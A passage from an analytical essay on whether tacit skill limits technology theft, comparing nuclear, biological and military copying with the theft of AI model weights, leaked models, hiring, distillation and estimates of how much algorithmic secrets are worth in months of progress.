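The two authors therefore also looked at how nuclear weapons had spread. By 1995, five states had followed the United States in testing them. According to the dates they collected, the Americans took about three years from the start of development to a first test, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France five each, China about nine and India about ten. Far more information was public by the 1960s than in 1945, so if information had been the main obstacle, the later programmes should have been faster. But the Americans had a wartime budget, and every state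 had to spend years producing nuclear material, so these figures don't show how much time each state spent acquiring skill.

Other facts count against the idea that the skill has to pass from person to person. The first tests by all five states seem to have succeeded, although the Soviet, French and Chinese teams had no significant personal contact with earlier designers. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the first laboratory's files, but its early tests failed, partly because it had chosen to try something new. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a newcomer knows from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work, and may find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

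Their evidence supports a modest claim. Missing skill probably cost these states time and effort, but it didn't stop any of the five.

### Novices with a library card

In the Nth Country Experiment of 1964, the laboratory at Livermore hired physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. They produced a "credible" design after three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), but nobody built or tested it.

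The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that when the government released the laboratory's summary, it showed that an official study more than thirty years old had in effect found no design secrets left. If so, producing a design on paper does not require an apprenticeship with experienced designers.

But a declassified document from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, shows that the organisers deliberately left out engineering and manufacture, for which Los Alamos had needed thousands of people. The laboratory nevertheless concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, which is a stronger claim than a paper exercise can support. Its reviewers also disagreed with some of the novices' calculations, according to the Nuclear Museum, but censors have blacked out so much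 of the critique that outsiders can't judge how serious the disagreement was. Without a test, only experienced designers could say whether the design was any good, and a real newcomer would have had none to ask.

### Germ weapons in five programmes

The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological weapons programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. She interviewed former American and Soviet scientists and studied archives. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she finds that such weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely perform as their makers hoped, however much the makers spend. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so specialised experience matters more.

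Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenges the common belief that bioweapons are easy to make. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, admits to having given talks on how easily someone could make them, and to having no satisfying answer when people asked why no large attack had happened. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this largely to the need for expertise and for an organisation that manages it well. Skilled people have to work together for a long time and share what goes wrong. Secrecy makes this harder, so a hidden programme suffers more than an open one.

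That finding poses a problem for anyone trying to protect know-how, because restrictions that protect a secret also slow down the people meant to use it. It also means her cases can't isolate the effect of tacit skill. When a programme failed, its scientists may have lacked experience, or their managers may have kept them from talking to one another. The five programmes also predate recent advances in biology and AI systems that might supply some of the missing skill.

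### Battleships and stealth fighters

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying other countries' weapons no longer saves either time or money. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what others paid to invent. The Gillis compare two attempts at copying. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the ship that had made older battleships obsolete, but China has struggled to match American fighters, even though it can use electronic espionage as well as imitation.

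In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli explain that complexity makes weapons harder to copy. A tiny flaw can make an aircraft fail or become visible to the enemy, so developers need years of testing to find such flaws. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), they argue that even with stolen plans, a country still has to go through its own long process of trial and error before it can produce the best weapons.

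Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, received the argument favorably. In The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019), he writes that if the Gillis are right, being first with a weapon may be worth more than it used to be, which would change how people think about the balance of power in Asia. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that they were pleased he largely agreed. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the journal that had published the original article, and the Gillis answered them there (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*).

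The comparison varies the country as well as the weapon. Germany in 1900 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China began much further behind, so the difference may be due to the countries as much as the weapons. The quick Soviet copy of the B-29, made between the two cases, also counts against the Gillis' argument, though they could reply that a 1940s bomber was still simple by today's standards. Two main cases and a counterexample can't settle how steeply the difficulty of copying weapons has risen.

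### When missing skill slows a thief

These studies suggest, as a rough rule, that the need for tacit skill slows a thief most when the system is complex, when feedback is slow and when the work is physical.

*Complexity* here means that the parts affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. The number of parts is a poor guide to it. Engineers could copy the B-29's many parts one at a time, but one laboratory's success with the TEA laser, which had very few parts, depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant.

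*Feedback* matters because someone who can quickly see the result of each attempt can learn by trial and error, without a teacher. The Glasgow physicists had to wait hours for each result, and a low reading could mean a bad crystal or a badly hung one. Weapon designers could run only a limited number of expensive tests, and each gave only partial measurements. Speed isn't enough, though, since the laser builders knew at once that a laser didn't work but didn't know why.

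Physical work adds variation that instructions can't remove. MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources complained that no two batches of the same material were quite alike, and said that people in the production plants learned to fill gaps in the specifications. For each weapon system, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

The rule comes from a handful of cases that scholars chose for other reasons, and nobody has tested it on new ones. The three conditions also tend to occur together. Stealth fighters and germ weapons meet all of them, so we can't tell from these cases which condition matters most. A determined thief can still succeed at a task that meets all three, as the Soviet bomb demonstrates. Libya's failure with its centrifuges fits the rule, but Libya may also have just run out of time.

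### Software

Software differs from physical objects because a copied program is identical to the original, so a thief has no uneven material to deal with and no scratched parts to judge. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that copying a program is much easier than writing it, whereas re-creating a lost skill may be as hard as developing it the first time.

Feedback is usually fast as well. A programmer can run a stolen program and see within seconds whether it starts, and if it doesn't, an error message will often point to the fault. The thief may not know which settings the program needs or which other programs it depends on, but that is relational knowledge, which the thief can get by trial and error or by stealing the owner's notes.

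A thief can run a large stolen program without understanding how it works. Changing it may take months of study or help from its authors, because its parts interact in ways that even they may not fully understand.

Feedback can also be slow in software when a fault appears only in rare conditions. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile hit a warehouse in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, because a Patriot defence battery's radar had failed to track it. MacKenzie traces the failure to an error of 0.0001 per cent in how the radar's software represented time. Programmers had already found the error, but the corrected version arrived the day after the attack. Anyone who had stolen the earlier version would have copied the fault too, and might not have noticed it until a missile got through.

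The weapon designers' own programs would have been the hardest thing for a spy to use well. They had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, and a spy could have copied one exactly and got the same answers. But the designers had compared those answers with real explosions and had some sense of when to doubt them, while a spy without access to tests would have had to trust the program.

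## Model weights: evidence from leaks and open releases

If AI models behave like other software, a thief should need little skill to run a stolen one. Several companies have in effect tested this by publishing the weights of large models, leaving outsiders to get them running.

### From a file to an answer

Running a model from its weight file also requires a description of its *architecture*, meaning the number and size of its layers of calculation and how the weights fit into them. This description is short. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, points out that an engineer could memorize it, and that a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

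*Serving software* uses the description to load the numbers and do the arithmetic. It splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the layers to get a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is finished. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this for most open-weight models.

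The arithmetic runs on *accelerators*, chips that do many multiplications at once. Their memory is often the tightest limit, because the chips need fast access to the weights for every token. Many large models divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, uses 16 of 896. This saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different experts.

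Finally, the chips need electricity. A server with eight of them draws about ten kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as four electric kettles. The rental price of a server includes this power.

### A trillion parameters

If a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the file, and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. A one-gigabit line carries a billion bits a second, so it can move the file's eight trillion bits in about two hours and thirteen minutes. A pocket-sized drive could also hold the file. RAND considers the size of these files an advantage for defenders, because a transfer that big is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

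Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight can only just hold the file. But the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to another Chinese model, allows a fifth more memory than the file takes up. With that allowance, the trillion-parameter model needs 1,200 gigabytes.

Developers can halve the file by rounding each number until it fits into half a byte, which usually costs a little accuracy.

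| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed at one byte per parameter | Chips needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 9 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 192 GB | 7 | 4 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 5 | 3 |

Servers usually come with four or eight chips, so people round these numbers up. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to a real model with a trillion parameters, lists eight H200s for the version that uses half a byte per parameter. Compression can save even more when a model starts with two bytes per parameter. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's model needs eight B200 chips at two bytes per parameter and two at half a byte.

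*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an H200 GPU for rent at $3.62 an hour in October 2026. Eight would cost about $29 an hour, or $21,000 for a month of continuous use. By comparison, RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Strangers with the file

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) gives its file size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. On the same day, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gave a single command to run it on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The vLLM team and its partner Inferact had built a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. On sixteen chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. An independent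 programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made part of Moonshot's published code run faster on older chips, and the vLLM team tested his improvements on newer ones within a day.

A thief could not have done this so quickly without Moonshot's help. In a preview five days before the release, vLLM (2026) reported that Moonshot had contributed code for a part of the design that ordinary serving software could not handle well, and that approved partners were already testing the system. A thief would have had to write that code or accept a slower model. Experienced engineers could probably write it in weeks, but few people have that experience.

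Much of the remaining difficulty is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could write down but a newcomer doesn't have. The vLLM guide to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, published on 9 September 2026, gives many examples. The model reasons at length before it answers unless the user turns this off, so a request with a low length limit can come back empty. The guide warns that this "reads as a broken model and is not". The "high" setting makes the model reason harder on DeepSeek's own service than in vLLM. On one type of AMD chip, a standard way of speeding up the software crashes every process. On two chips of another type, the model ran out of memory and would not start.

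Any of these problems could take a newcomer an afternoon or several to solve, but people found the answers by trial and error, and anyone can now read them. The guide also suggests checking that the model works by asking it for 17 times 19, a quicker test than any the Iranian engineers had when they were losing centrifuges.

Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easily others could run it at first, because Amazon had tuned it for its own chips. Two days later, Gupta reported in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that a technical website had tested the model on a rented server with eight H200s. Running it privately cost about twice what Amazon charges to run it for customers. Buying such a server would cost $400,000 to $500,000.

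Running a model privately is expensive because one user can't keep the chips busy. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, and the French company Mistral charges $2.10 for its open-weight model, Mistral Large 4. A server rented at $29 an hour would have to produce about 2,700 tokens a second to match Amazon's price. That is more than seven times what a single user got from Kimi K3, even with the helper model and twice as many chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* that a firm paid $13,200 a month for four chips to run a DeepSeek model, twice its bill for Anthropic's Claude. The firm couldn't beat DeepSeek's own price either.

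These figures would put off a business, which can pay someone else to run an open model. But a thief wants a model that its developer won't sell, or won't sell without restrictions, and would hardly be deterred by $29 an hour.

### Two early leaks

Open releases may make theft look easier than it is, because the developer wants outsiders to be able to use the model. Leaks are a better test in that respect. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

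Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released free software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, with the weights compressed to about half a byte each. Researchers at Stanford University then spent less than $600 adapting the same model to follow instructions. Neither project needed the leak, since Meta was already giving the weights to researchers, but anyone with the leaked files could use Gerganov's program.

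In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and users noticed that it was unusually good. A few days later Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

In both cases the leaker needed access to a file and, as far as anyone knows, used no special skill. Bousas had to teach the Avars, whereas these leakers only had to upload a file. The leaks fit the idea that a systems administrator can be as great a risk to weights as a leading researcher. They also suggest that a company's insiders include some people at other companies.

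But both leaked models had public designs, so neither leak shows how a thief would cope with an unfamiliar one. Meta had described LLaMA's architecture in a paper and released the code to run it, and Mistral had built its leaked model on a later Meta design. Both models were also much smaller than today's largest. A thief who took only the weights of a secret frontier model, written for unusual chips and in-house software, would have a harder time. RAND argues that the architecture is more difficult to protect than the weights, so a thief who got the weights might well get the architecture too.

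Public leaks are also the easiest to count. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might never find out.

### What the developer can no longer control

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch how people use it, refuse some requests, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. The developer can do none of this with a copy that somebody else is running. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this isn't a reliable safeguard either, because anyone who holds the weights can alter them. RAND concludes that someone with the weights could easily abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring".

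The developer also cannot take the model back. Meta could ask websites to remove LLaMA, but it had no way to find every copy. The Byzantines, by contrast, could in principle have recaptured the thirty-six siphons they lost at Mesembria.

### More chips, newer models

A thief needs many chips to use a model at scale. Eight are enough to run Kimi K3 for a few people, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 for a production service, according to GMI Cloud, which rents out chips. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* mentions customers planning installations of 2,000 chips. Compression may not help much. Yotta Labs (2026), which also rents out chips, notes that Kimi K3 already comes at half a byte per parameter and that shrinking it further usually makes it noticeably worse.

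How much the limit matters depends on what the thief wants to do. A criminal group looking for weaknesses in a few companies' networks might manage with one server. A government that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model for its research would need a large data centre, and with one it could probably train good models of its own. Stolen weights would still save it the cost and delay of a training run.

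A stolen model also falls behind as newer ones are released. DeepSeek replaced the weights of V4.1 Flash after five weeks and reported that the new weights raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, from 31.2 to 42.3. Anyone who had stolen the earlier version, from September, would have missed that improvement. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 (Mistral, 2025) and eleven months later recommended Large 4 instead.

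Model weights age at very different rates depending on the task. Amazon (2026) compared its Ergo model with several others, including two generations from OpenAI. On a test of scientific work, the older GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 out of 100 and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9. On DeepSWE, a programming test, they scored 69.2 and 71.2. Someone who had stolen GPT-5.5 would be far behind in science but hardly behind on DeepSWE. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 by ten points, so for those tasks the thief could have waited and downloaded a better model for free. Amazon chose the tests and had a product to promote, but the difference in science is too large for that to explain, and Ergo itself did poorly on the science test.

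A model's ageing protects its developer's commercial lead better than it protects the public. A rival that steals last year's model won't win many customers with it. But if a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, it can still do so a year later, unless the hospital has fixed the weaknesses. The Song learned to shield their buildings from the new Mongol trebuchets only after those machines had battered Xiangyang.

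### What stays in the laboratory

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes how Moonshot published the model along with a technical report, some of its own serving code, and tools for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A thief who took only the weights of a secret model would get none of these extras, and the tools around a model can matter a lot. GMI Cloud warns that switching test software can change a model's programming score by 10 to 26 points. A thief could use free tools instead, but might not get the performance that made the model worth stealing.

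The weights also don't show how the developer made them. Anyone can download Mistral Large 3, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* finds no information about the data Mistral used for either the main training or the later stages. To make a similar model from scratch, a thief would need data, methods and a great deal of computing power, and the file supplies none of these. Like the smiths of Tanegashima before their teacher arrived, the thief has a working example but no method for making one. The thief also doesn't get the developer's next model, which may already be better, unless they still have access.

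### The crew in the software

Model weights come close to being a captured siege engine that needs no crew, though someone skilled still has to get them running. Kimi K3 would have been of little use to most of its new owners without the specialists who write serving software. Every new trebuchet crew had to practise hauling together, but these specialists have to solve each problem only once. A million people can use the vLLM team's solution without meeting the team.

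The skill a thief needs depends on how unusual the stolen model is. If its design resembles a published one, a competent engineer with a rented server could probably have it running within days. If the design is new, the thief may need several very good engineers, who would have to work without the developer's help and could not safely ask strangers for advice. A government could find such people easily, but a small criminal group might not. If the thief published the weights instead, engineers anywhere could work on the problem, and the first to solve it could share the solution.

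## Training know-how: evidence from replication, hiring and the gap between laboratories

A thief who wants to train the next model, and not just run a stolen one, needs a training recipe and perhaps people who have carried one out. Companies that train frontier models rarely publish their methods and almost never publish their failures, so outsiders have to use indirect evidence to judge how much of the skill depends on experienced people. They can look at how soon rivals matched a breakthrough, what happened when researchers changed employers, and how far free models trail the best commercial ones.

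### What kind of secret

The highest well-known estimate of what these secrets are worth comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that if American companies protected their methods until AI could match human experts, those methods could be worth as much as ten to a hundred times more computing power. His main reason was that each year AI developers were learning to do the same work with about a third of the computing power they had needed the year before, and these savings compound. He also thought companies would soon run out of text to train on, so whoever found a way round the shortage would have an advantage that rivals couldn't match by adding chips. Because the leading companies had stopped publishing, he expected open models to fall far behind.

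Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, come close to the opposite view. Buck, a safety researcher who works outside the companies but talks to their staff, guesses that working at one would tell him about as much as seeing public news and rumours 2.5 months early. Staff he asked gave a similar figure. He doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. But his estimate covers information that would help him make AI safe, and he ranks training techniques as the least important part of that. A rival trying to build a model might value the same access much more.

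One reader replied that many trade secrets had stayed out of public research, though they moved more freely between companies. The reader said they did not know how to reconcile this with the quality of the open models.

The podcasters Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli put more weight on engineering. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), an interviewer asked them whether a state that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for months would have all it needed. Wang thought it would not, because training very large models takes hard-won expertise in running thousands of chips together, and some of that expertise applies only to one company's data centre. Fanelli added that a company needs specialists in algorithms, systems and hardware, and that someone with a brilliant idea in one area may know little about the others.

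Aschenbrenner and Buck disagree about the value of explicit knowledge, much of which an insider could pass on in a conversation. Wang describes something closer to tacit knowledge, spread across a whole team. People may carry both kinds. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told American senators that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently take them to new employers in their heads (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Such secrets could be sent equally well in writing, as could the knowledge Bousas carried, on one reading of his story.

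AI companies behave as if they have know-how worth hiding. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that Anthropic was worried about helping its rivals, but they may already know much of what it removed.

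### Reasoning models, from one company to four

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Buck and Anders trace the project to at least November 2023, so OpenAI had kept it secret for at least ten months. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method.

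Three rivals had reasoning models within seven months of o1's release. The Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, R1, is dated 22 January 2025, four months after o1. Anthropic announced a model with "extended thinking" on 24 February. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability score, dates Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March and puts it among the reasoning models that set a new record.

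Seven months is much less time than most of the weapons in earlier sections took to spread, and nobody has shown that any of the three companies needed a defector. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A competitor who used o1 could see that long reasoning worked, much as the Song could see what a counterweight did for a trebuchet. But the three companies may have started before o1 appeared, or heard about the method through gossip, so seven months may understate how long it takes to copy the method from scratch.

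A company can also have a reasoning model well before it has a very good one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores separately. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up in the same way only in late 2025, although it had released a reasoning model that February. nostalgebraist suggests that this was the same improvement arriving about a year later.

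If so, Anthropic picked up the idea within months but took much longer to get the full benefit, as one would expect from Wang's account of hard-won expertise. But a shortage of chips could also have caused the delay, and many people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up instead to the help its researchers were getting from AI programming agents. nostalgebraist concedes that the data are sparse and noisy, and one delay at one company is weak evidence for a general claim about skill.

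### What a published recipe leaves out

DeepSeek described its methods in technical reports and released the weights. It put the computing cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at $5.6 million, but said that this left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Much of that hardware would have had other uses, so failed experiments can't account for the whole difference. A reader of the reports learns what worked without paying for the failed attempts, but learns little about why they failed and will miss that information most when something goes wrong.

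Companies that release weights also tend to hide the mixture of data they train on. Buck and Anders mention this but don't think it matters much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a reason to think it does. They took public model designs and public training text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the oldest design to the newest cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3.7, while moving from the oldest data to the newest cut it by a factor of 12.

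Their models were tiny by frontier standards, and they tested only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. But if data matters roughly as much at full size, a large part of what a rival lacks is data rather than ideas or practical skill. Toner describes collections of several trillion words, which no departing employee could remember, though a thief could copy the files, just as they could copy the model's weights. An employee could remember how the company filtered its text, and a rival could then apply the same filters to its own.

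Collins's laser builders are therefore a doubtful guide to pretraining. They had the published articles and still needed a visit from someone who had built a laser, whereas Patel and Han trained working models from public materials alone. The comparison would be fairer at full scale, where chips fail and software has to synchronize thousands of them, but nobody outside the leading companies has tried to follow a recipe at that scale, and few could afford to.

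### Hiring the people

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to acquire training know-how by recruiting researchers from rival laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta already had chips, data and money, so like the smiths of Tanegashima it seemed to lack only people with the know-how.

Meta's hiring did not produce quick results. Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026 came from OpenAI or Google. When Toner gave senators examples of frontier systems in April 2026, she named models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but not Meta. Her list was not meant to be complete, however, and less than a year had passed since the hiring. A new team has to learn to work together, prepare data and complete a long training run before anyone can judge it. Meta's case is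 therefore evidence against the idea that a few expensive recruits can deliver a leading model within months, but only weak evidence of what they might achieve in two or three years.

Earlier moves had mixed results. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Fanelli said in the interview published in 2024 that their model Claude had matched GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, even though they had not been gone long. He took this as a sign of how fast the knowledge goes out of date. Anthropic later joined the leaders, but by then it had raised a great deal of money and done years of its own research, so nobody can say how much it owed to what its founders had learned at OpenAI. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and Fanelli judged Mistral's model better than LLaMA for its size.

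Wang thought that ideas spread between companies mainly because people change jobs and talk at parties in San Francisco. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs resemble Epstein's travelling craftsmen more than Orban, since most are looking for a better job and join companies full of people with similar training. Their new employer may get only a small advantage from any one of them.

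Another comment on Buck and Anders's post argues that reading about everyone's experiments is less useful than questioning the people who ran them or running your own. Collins found the same with lasers. When a run fails, a company that has hired a researcher can ask them about problems that stolen reports may not cover.

### Learning from the answers

A rival can also learn from a model without an insider or stolen weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks and adds its answers to the student's training data. Companies do this openly with their own models. Google, for example, distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

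Distillation causes disputes when the teacher model belongs to another company. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models, in breach of their terms of service. Anthropic's report was the most detailed. According to Toner's summary, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach, so Anthropic had to judge which accounts were distilling. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. Toner nevertheless considers the evidence strong that Chinese companies use the technique.

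Toner is less sure how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. It can't reproduce a whole model, because the student model still needs its own design, pretraining and computing power. It lets a developer speed up or skip some steps, chiefly producing good training data. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress depends on theft, since their researchers are inventive themselves.

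The Song copied the Mongols' trebuchet after coming under attack from it, which took builders who understood trebuchets well enough to work out the mechanism. A distiller also learns from what a machine does, by training a student model on a teacher model's answers. This takes engineers, but they don't have to work out why the teacher gave a particular answer, because the training process picks up the pattern from the examples. Some of the teacher's skill therefore passes to the student without anyone putting it into words. Passing on such unstated skill used to be the reason for sending a person.

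A company can limit this by not selling its best model, because a distiller can learn only from a model it can use. Buck and Anders expect leading companies to keep more to themselves if one of them pulls clearly ahead.

### The lag, and what it hides

Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fall far behind has not come true so far. In Amazon's December 2026 comparison, its open-weight model Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on private programming tasks. Toner still named GPT-5.4 as a frontier system on 22 April, so GPT-5.5 was probably no more than about seven months old. On those tasks, an open model trailed the frontier by perhaps seven months or more, depending on how far newer closed models had moved ahead, but certainly not by several years. Ergo was much weaker in science, so the gap there is presumably longer.

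This is the best evidence for Buck's view that there is little secret technique, but it's weaker than it looks. As he and Anders acknowledge, the makers of open models probably used a lot of distillation, so the models may be closer to the frontier than their makers' methods are. A company could be a year behind in know-how but only seven months behind in test scores. Another commenter on their post suspects that open models also do better in tests than in use, because their developers concentrate on programming and take less care to keep test questions out of the training data.

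The short lag between laboratories eases concern about a monopoly, but it is alarming for anyone who relies on secrecy. It doesn't show whether the know-how is tacit, since a rival can reach a similar result by acquiring the same know-how, developing its own, or learning from the answers of the leader's model.

### Turning secrets into months

*Effective compute*, a developer's physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, gives a rough way to compare these claims. By this measure, a method that does the same job with half the computing power is equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

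Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives this estimate alongside two others, of seven and a half months and six months. The six-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves fourfold a year.

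If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a stolen insight that halves it saves a rival eight months. An improvement by a factor of *k* saves 8 × log₂ *k* months, so making up for a tenfold shortage of computing power takes about 27 months of progress (8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 26.6). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for progress seven times as fast, which recent figures from OpenAI might seem to suggest.

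| Gain in efficiency, or shortage of chips | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 6 months | Seven times faster than the 8-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 6 months | 1.1 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 10 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 20 months | 3.8 months |
| 100 times | 53 months | 40 months | 7.6 months |

On this scale, Aschenbrenner's secrets would equal between two and four and a half years, while Buck's 2.5 months would equal only about a quarter more computing power. They were estimating different things, and Aschenbrenner meant secrets that companies had yet to discover, but the gap still gives an idea of how much informed people can disagree.

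Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and methods that are twice as efficient, which gives it twenty times the effective compute. If the rival's chips stayed the same, it would need about 35 months of ordinary progress to match the leader's present model. Stealing all the leader's methods would save eight of those months and leave 27, because the rival would still have only a tenth as many chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, frontier developers have been increasing their computing power fivefold a year. If the rival did the same after the theft, and its methods improved threefold a year, its effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. It would match the leader's present model in about ten months, though by then the leader would have a better one.

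The same insight may also help a rival more if that rival has more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and four times in a run 100,000 times bigger. If efficiency doubles every eight months, stealing the technique would save a developer about one month at the smaller scale and sixteen months at the larger.

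### If progress has sped up

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well thirteen of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict a sample of the company's own code after pretraining. Researchers call the size of the prediction errors *pretraining loss*, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

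If efficiency had also begun to improve seven times as fast, it would double about every five weeks, and a rival could make up a tenfold shortage of chips in under four months. Most algorithmic secrets would hardly be worth stealing, because they would be out of date before a thief could finish a training run.

A doubling every five weeks is almost certainly too extreme, because it means a gain of more than a thousand times in a year. The loss also falls when a company uses more chips, so the figures don't separate better methods from bigger training runs. The slow period was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The sevenfold figure therefore compares one company's good year with its own bad few years, while the eight-month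 rate is an average over the whole field.

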